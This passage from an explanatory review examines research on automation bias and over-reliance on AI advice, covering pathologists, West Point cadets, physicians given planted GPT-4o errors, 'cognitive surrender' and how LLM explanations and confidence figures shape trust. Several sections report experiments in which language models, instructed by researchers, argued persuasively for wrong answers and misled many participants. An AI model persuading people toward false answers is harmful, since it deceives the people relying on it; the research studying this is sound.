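where $F$ is the estimate made with AI, $I$ is the participant's independent estimate, $A$ is the AI prediction and $c$ is a constant. A pathologist who first estimated 20 per cent and then saw a prediction of 40 would end up at about 29, leaving the constant aside. She has rejected the AI system's number, but she has still crossed the 25 per cent line. If the true figure is 22, moderate anchoring has turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

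Giving the machine nearly half the weight can be sensible when the two estimates are independent and similarly accurate, as it was for the size of a nodule. Participants could also tell good advice from bad to some extent. They gave the prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Ideally, they would have given much less weight to the bad predictions.

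Automation bias occurred in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 per cent. Most of the 560 offered no opportunity for it, because the AI's prediction was right or the participant had already been wrong. The rate among cases where it could have occurred must therefore be higher, though people often quote figures like the 7 per cent as the risk of being misled.

AI advice also corrected 29 wrong verdicts, but it made 38 correct ones wrong. The average error in the estimates still fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. The system might therefore suit a hospital that needs an accurate percentage, but one that only needs to know whether the figure is above or below 25 per cent would have reason to hesitate.

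Part of both effects may have nothing to do with AI. People rarely give the same estimate twice, and no group repeated the task without AI. A pathologist who guessed much too high the first time would probably come closer to the truth two weeks later even without AI. If the AI prediction was also near the truth, she would seem to have moved towards it. The weight of 0.44 is therefore probably too high, and some of the 38 cases may be ordinary variation around the cut-off.

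### Time pressure and experience

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right verdicts that changed to match wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI system, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Participants relied somewhat more on AI when they were short of time, a statistically significant difference, but they did not make more automation-bias errors. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure appears to make such errors more severe, but the 8.4-point difference in severity could easily be due to chance. It is based on only 19 widely varying cases in each condition and has a standard error of about 6 points.

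More experienced participants relied less on the AI system. The model predicts a reliance score about 0.18 lower for someone with more than 15 years' experience than for someone with less than five, but only two participants had less than five. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced people may also ignore good advice. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions while still benefiting from right ones, but the pathology study doesn't show whether experience helped its participants do the same.

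Experience doesn't protect people from every kind of automation error. A study by Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. An experienced operator may be good at judging a machine's recommendations but still be slow to notice when it fails to make one.

Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on AI, while those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more. The second result may simply mean that people feel more confident after following advice. A radiologist's confidence in her final answer is therefore poor evidence that she has checked it.

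The study was small, and the researchers recruited participants through an existing professional network. They acknowledge that a countdown differs from the pressure of a long queue of specimens, and that the AI system's explanations of its predictions may have increased trust. Pathologists in the clinic would usually also know something about the patient.

### West Point cadets and the public

Soldiers may have only seconds to judge whether an aircraft is friendly. Kahn and colleagues tested this kind of decision in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course and offered them a tiny amount of course credit for taking part.

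The comparison group came from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 2022, they gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China. They found people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

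Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", saw their first answer again and could change it. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and others read that testing was still under way.

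The main analysis covers only AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Received right advice and did not switch | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

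The percentages in the last two rows are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the modelled chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets (interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The cadets were less prone to automation bias on both measures.

The last row must include cases in which participants had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues count every case in the row as algorithm aversion, and conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The advice was correct in about half of the cadets' rounds, or roughly 258, and the cadets' 229 cases in the last row are nearly nine in ten of those. The cadets answered 77 per cent of the practice rounds correctly, so they can't have disagreed with correct advice that often.

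A rough estimate can separate agreement from rejection if we assume that exactly half of the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as practice answers.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice contradicted a right first answer | about 199 | about 414 |
| Participant followed it | 20 (10%) | 143 (35%) |
| Right advice contradicted a wrong first answer | about 59 | about 382 |
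| Participant rejected it | about 30 (51%) | about 304 (80%) |

Rejecting right advice is still more common than following wrong advice in both groups, but for cadets the numbers are now 30 and 20 instead of 229 and 20. The groups may also really differ in "aversion", despite their nearly identical rates. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, since practice had no time limit. If cadets' first answers were only 65 per cent accurate, they would have rejected right advice about 61 times out of 90.

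Even these rejections don't count as algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which requires a machine at least as accurate as the person. The advice was right only about half the time, no better than chance when choosing between "friendly" and "enemy", so cadets would have done best to ignore it. They couldn't know this, because the researchers described some of the advisers as well tested and didn't tell them after each round whether the advice had been right.

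Much of the effect may not be specific to machines. Neither the cadets nor the public were significantly more likely to switch for an AI system than for a human analyst. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent) as when it had not (4.6 per cent), while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as its comparison of conditions does, so the contrast between conditions is more informative than the exact percentages.

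Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. All the cadets were American, 72 per cent were men, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI. The analysis controls for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, but it can't separate the effect of attending West Point from the effects of survey year or nationality. Practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence that the cadets weren't just better at recognising aircraft.

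The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The cadets' results are consistent with this, since they still followed wrong advice in about one in twelve of the rounds where they received it. Training might reduce the bias, but showing this would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to training.

### When over-reliance or under-reliance matters more

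Under-reliance also explained most of the lost accuracy in the four clinical studies that did not achieve synergy. In the cockpit and mammography experiments, by contrast, people often followed wrong advice.

One possible reason is that the clinicians in those four studies and the participants in the aircraft task gave an answer immediately before seeing the machine's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The pilots and the mammography readers did not answer first. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis.

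The number of mistakes from over-reliance and under-reliance also depends on how often each can occur. In the main example of the 1,000 scans, the radiologist followed wrong advice in 50 of the 100 cases where it could mislead her, and rejected right advice in 68 of the 170 cases where it could correct her. Under-reliance therefore led to more wrong answers, although she was more likely to follow wrong advice than to reject right advice.

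Over-reliance becomes the larger problem in this example if each of its errors does more than 1.36 times as much harm as an error of under-reliance. But under-reliance can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down.

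Most of these comparisons don't measure errors of omission. The mammography readers and the pathologists always had a suggestion to consider, and participants in the aircraft task couldn't revise an answer when no advice came. Only the cockpit experiments tested what people do when a machine fails to flag a problem. A hospital whose program only marks suspicious spots therefore can't use the error rates from the other studies to predict how many unmarked tumours its radiologists will miss.

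## Over-reliance on language models

The aids in the cockpit and mammography experiments gave short outputs, such as an instruction or a rating, that the user could check against an instrument or an image. A language model answers in sentences. Suppose the radiologist sees a pattern on a scan that she doesn't recognize and asks a chatbot what might cause it. The chatbot lists four diseases, gives reasons for each and recommends a test.

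The chatbot's reasons may persuade her even if its answer is wrong, because a language model can write as fluently about a disease that doesn't fit as about one that does. She can recheck a marked spot in seconds, but to check this answer she would have to read up on each disease and think of any that the chatbot left out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that the harder an AI system's output is to confirm independently, the more users defer to it. A single answer can lead her to make both errors of automation bias, by ordering the wrong test and overlooking a disease that was not on the list.

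People choose whether to consult a chatbot as well as whether to follow its answer. They often consult one about things they don't know, which is when they are least able to notice a mistake. Researchers therefore need to report how often people consult the chatbot and, when they do, how often they follow its answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent language could make automation bias more likely, but found no studies that tested this directly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came close to testing it in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In one of their experiments, 420 students answered tricky two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then received advice on five of them. The last piece of advice was always wrong and concerned the student's most confident correct answer. Students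 who saw only a line stating the wrong answer adopted it 17 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those who discussed the question with a language model that argued for the wrong answer.

The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and a conversation takes up more of a student's time than a single line does. The gap therefore can't be attributed to fluency alone, but it shows that an accompanying argument can make a wrong answer much more convincing.

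### Physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) tested whether training protects doctors from such errors. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, along with ordinary reference material. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

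Three doctors scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The preprint gives an interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the 14-point difference. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on each of those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. If those who didn't consult it were unaffected, the loss among those who did was nearer 40 points.

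All 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the training was not enough, but it can't show whether the training helped. A follow-up trial tested a nudge to make physicians more selective.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so its 14-point difference combines the harm done by wrong recommendations with the loss of right ones in the three cases with planted errors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the earlier trial whose cases Everett and colleagues reused, found that American physicians without a chatbot scored 74 per cent on a similar scale, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent in Pakistan. The doctors and their training differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but physicians with the flawed recommendations may have done no worse than they would have done alone.

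### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician who read the same mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might also have scored 14 points lower, so the drop may not be evidence of a bias towards machines.

A trial could settle this by giving another group of physicians the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but presenting them as a colleague's opinion. If these physicians did as badly as those who believed the text came from ChatGPT, the harm would come from the wrong information. If they did clearly better, the machine label would be adding to the harm. Comparing both groups with physicians given no advice would show how far each fell below unaided performance. The trial should also record whether physicians looked anything up before accepting a recommendation,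 because automation bias means skipping that check.

If physicians trust machines too much, a hospital needs to correct their view of machines. If they trust any well-argued opinion too much, a course on the weaknesses of AI will address only part of the problem, and the hospital would do better to require a second look at every suggested diagnosis.

The evidence suggests that the content of advice influences people more than whether it is labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The cadets and members of the public who judged aircraft were not significantly more likely to switch their answers for an AI system than for a human analyst, and labelling personal advice as AI-generated did not weaken its effect. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, again assigning each adviser an answer to defend. On the last question, the model persuaded people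 to choose a false answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for human advisers.

The model's messages, however, were about four times as long as the human advisers', and nobody told participants what kind of adviser they had. People who talked to a human guessed no better than chance, with 53 per cent believing they were talking to an AI system. They were persuaded about equally often whether they believed this (51 per cent) or not (47 per cent). The model's advantage therefore probably came from what it wrote. On this evidence, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu may be right that people don't trust advice more just because it comes from a machine, but a language model can still do more damage than a colleague because it argues better for a wrong answer.

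### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) did include a group without AI in their preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

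The three experiments covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where each trial was one participant's attempt at one question. The questions came from a seven-item version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions that bring a wrong answer easily to mind. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

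In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. For each question, hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed the AI's answer, among trials with the chat open | | 92.7% | 79.8% |
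| Answered correctly, among all trials | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Participants scored about 25 points higher than people working alone when the AI was right and about 14 points lower (rounded to 15 in the preprint's abstract) when it was wrong.

News reports differ on how often people followed the AI's wrong answers. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports 79.8 per cent, the preprint's figure for its first experiment. Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, in Ars Technica, reports 73.2 per cent, the preprint's figure for all three experiments combined. Both figures cover only trials in which the AI was wrong and the participant opened the chat. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat in 52.8 per cent of the trials in which the AI was wrong, so they followed the wrong answer in about 42 per cent of those trials overall.

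Even the 42 per cent includes people whom the AI did not mislead, because the planted error was the one that people tend to make anyway. Those working alone got 54 per cent of the questions wrong. If the wrong AI had no effect on people who left the chat closed, the whole loss of 14.3 points came from the trials with the chat open. That is about 27 fewer right answers per 100 of those trials (14.3 divided by 0.528, the share of trials with the chat open). Many of the others who followed the wrong answer would have been wrong without it.

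Shaw and Nave count every trial in which someone followed a wrong AI answer as cognitive surrender, and every trial in which someone rejected a wrong answer and answered correctly as offloading. This doesn't match their definition, which depends on whether people scrutinized the answer. A participant who worked through the explanation for a wrong answer and found it convincing is counted as having surrendered, while one who copied a right answer without reading the question is not. The experiments therefore measure over-reliance well but provide only weak evidence of how much people thought.

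Access to AI also raised participants' confidence in their answers, from 65 to 77 per cent. Some increase was reasonable, because their average accuracy rose from 45.8 to about 51 per cent with an AI system that was right about half the time. But their confidence rose roughly twice as much. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after each question, people with AI were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong.

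In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right, but followed wrong answers about as often (72 per cent) as people without a time limit (75 per cent).

In the third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among participants without rewards or feedback. Shaw and Nave conclude that combining rewards and feedback reduces cognitive surrender. However, the combination also improved people's reasoning without AI.

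| Answered correctly | Without rewards or feedback | With both |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss when the AI was wrong | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

The loss from wrong advice did not shrink. It may have grown, but the first row is too imprecise to be sure because each participant answered only one question without AI. Participants may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they had worked out more of the right answers themselves.

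### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether participants were right or wrong, but in many jobs the safest answer is to admit that one doesn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied the same concern by asking 3,132 participants, across five experiments, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used was wrong almost every time.

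In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6 per cent. In a repeat with prerecorded answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in some search engines, they were 35 and 1 per cent. Across the experiments that did not pay participants for accuracy, those with AI answered 9.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 per cent for those without it. Only one experiment asked about confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

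Without payment, participants had little reason to decline to answer, because a wrong guess was no worse for them than "I don't know". In three of the experiments, some participants therefore gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money if they declined. In the first of these, participants without AI answered 33 per cent of questions correctly and declined 21 per cent. Participants with AI answered 17 per cent correctly and declined 2 per cent. Under the payment rule, these results amount to an average loss over the six questions of about 8 cents without AI and 38 cents with it.

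Payment made people with access to the AI consult it less and answer more accurately. In the two experiments where a reminder accompanied every question, payment also made them decline to answer more often, but they still did so in only 7 or 8 per cent of cases, compared with about 40 per cent for paid participants without AI.

Under this rule, a person should answer whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 74, so answering was usually sensible given what they believed. Their mistake was overconfidence, which a larger penalty for wrong answers may not correct unless it prompts them to check.

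### When accepting every answer pays

Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment didn't know how bad the AI's advice was, and a person who has found chatbots right about most things has good reason to expect a right answer about a film. Their reliance on the AI may therefore have been sensible delegation, although the researchers argue that it can't have been because the AI was nearly always wrong. The experiment shows that expecting a right answer can lead to mistakes, but it doesn't show that the expectation is irrational.

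Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be the best choice when a system is statistically superior, and their first experiment makes it possible to estimate how good the system would have to be. Let $p$ be the share of questions that the AI answers correctly. Someone who accepts every answer will be right on that share, so she beats the average unaided participant once $p$ is above 45.8 per cent. Participants with AI were more selective. If they went on using it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be

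$$0.710\,p + 0.315\,(1-p)$$

This is higher than 45.8 per cent once $p$ is above about 36 per cent. Accepting every answer beats this selective use once $p$ is above about 52 per cent.

| AI answers correctly | Person alone | Optional use, as in the experiment | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 43% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| 80% | 46% | 63% | 80% |
| 95% | 46% | 69% | 95% |

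When the AI is right 50 per cent of the time, the rate the researchers chose, what people do makes little difference. If it were right 95 per cent of the time and participants kept the same habits, they would lose 26 points by not accepting every answer, largely because they left the chat closed for nearly half of the questions. Under-reliance would then be a larger problem than over-reliance.

Something similar may have happened in the trial by Goh and colleagues. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored about 90 per cent. Physicians with access would therefore have scored higher by submitting the model's answers unchanged. The trial used written cases, so it doesn't follow that doctors should defer to a chatbot when treating patients.

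Studying an aid that is wrong half the time also reveals little about how people should treat one that rarely errs, because disagreement with the aid means something different in each case. Suppose a person who answers 458 of 1,000 questions correctly consults an AI system whose errors are unrelated to hers.

| | AI right on 50% | AI right on 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 271 | 515 |
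| Only the person is right | 229 | 23 |
| AI's share of these cases | 54% | 96% |

She should think hard whenever she disagrees with the first system, because the two are almost equally likely to be right. When she disagrees with the second, insisting on her own answer would usually make things worse. If she defers to it, she will be wrong in 4 per cent of these cases, but an experimenter who looks only at the cases where she is wrong would see a person who always follows wrong advice.

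The rates in the experiments might not apply to a more accurate aid. People may check less when errors are rare, because they attend to other things, and could then follow more than 80 per cent of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave also planted errors at random, whereas a real model fails more on some kinds of question than on others. The relevant value of $p$ is the model's accuracy on the kind of question being asked, so the radiologist can't use a chatbot's score on common diseases to decide whether to believe it about a rare one.

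A user can accept a chatbot's answer, ignore it, or check it. If the chatbot is usually right, she may check many answers before finding an error. That is worthwhile if an error could lead to a missed cancer, but not if it could only spoil a dinner. Accepting answers unchecked can therefore be rational for many everyday questions and reckless for a few, even if the same model is equally accurate on both.

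### Users often cannot tell a good aid from a bad one

The case for deference depends on the user having a reasonable idea of $p$. Jones and colleagues tested whether people form one through experience. In their first two experiments, students discussed four questions with a language model that was right every time, half the time or never. The model then argued against their answer to a fifth question. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second.

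| Students who adopted the model's answer to the fifth question | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the model's influence. The third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and it gave a similar result even though the last question was one they had answered correctly with great confidence. With feedback, the reliable model led 67 per cent of them to abandon their right answer, and the unreliable one led 21 per cent to do so. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

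People seem to trust a model from the start, rather than coming to trust it after seeing it perform well. In these experiments, their reliance was high from the first question and fell only when they learned that the model had been wrong. This weakens the argument that deferring to a model is reasonable. If people accept advice from good and bad models alike, then accepting it from a good one is the right choice but not the result of good judgement.

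The students noticed some errors. In the first four questions of the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the model persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it defended a true answer and 48 per cent when it defended a false one. They resisted individual false claims when they were confident of their own answer, but they didn't conclude that the model was unreliable, so they trusted it no less on the next question.

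Students also had a reason to listen to any adviser. The researchers had chosen questions that mislead people, and in the first two experiments students initially got 49 per cent right, about what they would have got by guessing between two options. The model had instructions to deceive them, whereas an ordinary chatbot has no instructions to defend its mistakes. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how often people give in, but the difference between feedback and no feedback still holds, because the model had the same instructions in both cases.

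Whoever supplies a language model can often measure its accuracy more easily than the people who use it. A hospital, for example, can test a chatbot on each kind of case and give its radiologists the success rates. A radiologist would need years of patients and follow-up results to learn those rates herself, and until then she would base her trust on how well the chatbot writes.

### Evidence from clinics

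Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which instead tested spoken consultations with simulated patients. A physician working on a written case has only to weigh the advice, while one in a clinic can question the patient again but has less time to read what the chatbot wrote.

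The people who benefit from a language model's advice may also be the ones at risk from it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased output markedly reduced the gain, and asking the model to reason further did not restore it. A hospital that gave the chatbot only to specialists to avoid this risk would therefore lose most of the benefit.

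*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence from a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. The researchers looked for traces of PreA's output in the physicians' notes. A program trained to tell notes written with PreA from notes written without it did little better than chance. The two sets of notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

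The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the model's text. It counts against wholesale copying, which would probably have left a recognisable style or pattern of decisions. But the notes would look the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot. A physician who accepts a wrong suggestion can also describe the diagnosis in her own words. If this happened with one patient in 200, the average note would hardly change. To find such cases, a hospital would have to identify the chatbot's wrong suggestions and check what the physician did after each one.

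## How to show the advice and what feedback to give

A hospital that wants a radiologist to decide with the program's help still has to choose how to present the program's answer and what feedback to give her. It can show the answer alone or with reasons and a confidence figure, and either before or after she reads the scan. It can also choose whether to tell her later which answer was correct, hers or the program's. These choices can change what she does when the program's answer differs from hers, even though they don't make the program more accurate.

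In the main example, the radiologist keeps her correct answer on 50 per cent of the 100 scans where the program wrongly contradicts her. She adopts the program's correct answer on 60 per cent of the 170 scans where she is wrong. Suppose a new display shifts each rate by 10 percentage points.

| Effect of the new display | Keeps her right answer | Adopts the program's right answer | Scans right |
|---|---|---|---|
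| None | 50% | 60% | 802 |
| She follows the program more, right or wrong | 40% | 70% | 809 |
| She follows the program less, right or wrong | 60% | 50% | 795 |
| She distinguishes right from wrong advice better | 60% | 70% | 829 |

In the second row, the display has only persuaded her to follow the program, and her score still rises because the program is right more often than she is when they disagree. If the two were equally accurate, the gains and losses would cancel out. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a display has improved anyone's judgement, so researchers have to report separately how people responded to right advice and to wrong advice.

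### Explanations

The usual argument for explanations is that a person who sees the machine's reasons will notice when they are bad. In several experiments, people who saw explanations scored higher than people working alone, which seemed to support this. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the machine in these experiments was generally much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with such a machine would have raised their score. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51 per cent, the machine 87 per cent and the two together 75 per cent.

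Bansal and his co-authors therefore chose questions on which the AI system was about as accurate as the average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a reasoning question.

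People working with the AI system did better than either people or the system alone in every condition, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the confidence figure. Explanations often raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, so the net change was minimal. Explaining both possible answers whenever the system was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy either.

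Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people form a general impression of the machine's competence because evaluating every explanation takes effort, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. Suppose a thorough check takes the radiologist four minutes, but a mark on the suspicious spot lets her check a positive verdict in 30 seconds. If such verdicts are wrong 18 per cent of the time, she finds an error about every 3 minutes of checking instead of every 22. A paragraph about why the spot looks malignant might save her no time, since she would have to check the paragraph too.

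A mark on an image helps the user check only the spot it points to. When the program displays "no finding", the user still has to search the whole image to check that result. Marks can therefore make errors of commission easier to avoid while leaving errors of omission as likely as before.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can produce a plausible argument for almost any answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such arguments affect people who can follow them but can't solve the problem themselves. They showed high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

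The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the model's answer. Another saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of this trace. For the fourth group, a second model wrote an argument for the answer, and for the fifth, it wrote arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
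|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and his co-authors, reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that both traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, though the results for one-sided arguments fit it to some extent. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47 per cent, compared with 41 to 44 per cent in the other groups.

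The group shown arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, 7 percentage points less than the group with no explanation. This is promising but could easily be due to chance, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, which gives a difference between two groups a standard error of about 7 points.

Two-sided arguments also have a drawback when the machine is usually right, because most of the arguments against its answers are then arguments against right answers. If 950 of 1,000 answers were right and people accepted answers at the rates in the table, those who saw both sides would judge about 670 correctly, compared with about 736 for those who saw the trace.

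Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They rated 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments as helpful but only 57 per cent of the traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. For traces they found unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent of the answers and judged 67 per cent correctly. If a hospital chose its display by asking radiologists which explanations they liked, it might well choose the most persuasive ones.

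### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure is quicker to read than an explanation, but it can mislead if it is badly calibrated. Suppose the program attaches one of four figures to each of the 1,000 scans.

| Displayed confidence | Scans | Program right | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 400 | 384 | 96% |
| 90% | 300 | 267 | 89% |
| 80% | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| 70% | 100 | 45 | 45% |

The program is nearly calibrated on the 700 easier scans but badly overconfident on the 300 difficult ones. The radiologist is right on 68 per cent of the difficult scans. If her accuracy is the same in both lower rows and she believes the "80 per cent", she will defer to the program when they disagree, even though she is right more often on those scans. The hospital can fix this by using its records to replace each displayed figure with the program's actual accuracy, as long as new scans resemble the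 old ones.

Good calibration isn't enough. If the program displayed "82 per cent" on every scan, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help the radiologist decide which scans to check. A useful figure also has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property called discrimination. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that on three sets of questions about detecting deception, the confidence of the language model GPT-5-mini distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, a problem that relabelling the figures can't fix.

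Even a confidence score that discriminates well doesn't show which of the answers sharing that score are wrong. In the table, the system is wrong on 76 of the 200 scans marked "80 per cent". Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right from wrong answers with the same score. The radiologist needs other information, such as last year's scan.

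### What users read into a chatbot's answer

Chatbots usually show no confidence figure, so users have to infer one from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared what users infer with the model's internal confidence. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each option. In an illustration from the paper, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 46 per cent, but a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that it is right at 95 per cent.

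The study had 301 American participants and used three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's own estimate of that probability.

When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence figures did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This may help explain why GPT-5's long messages were so persuasive in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

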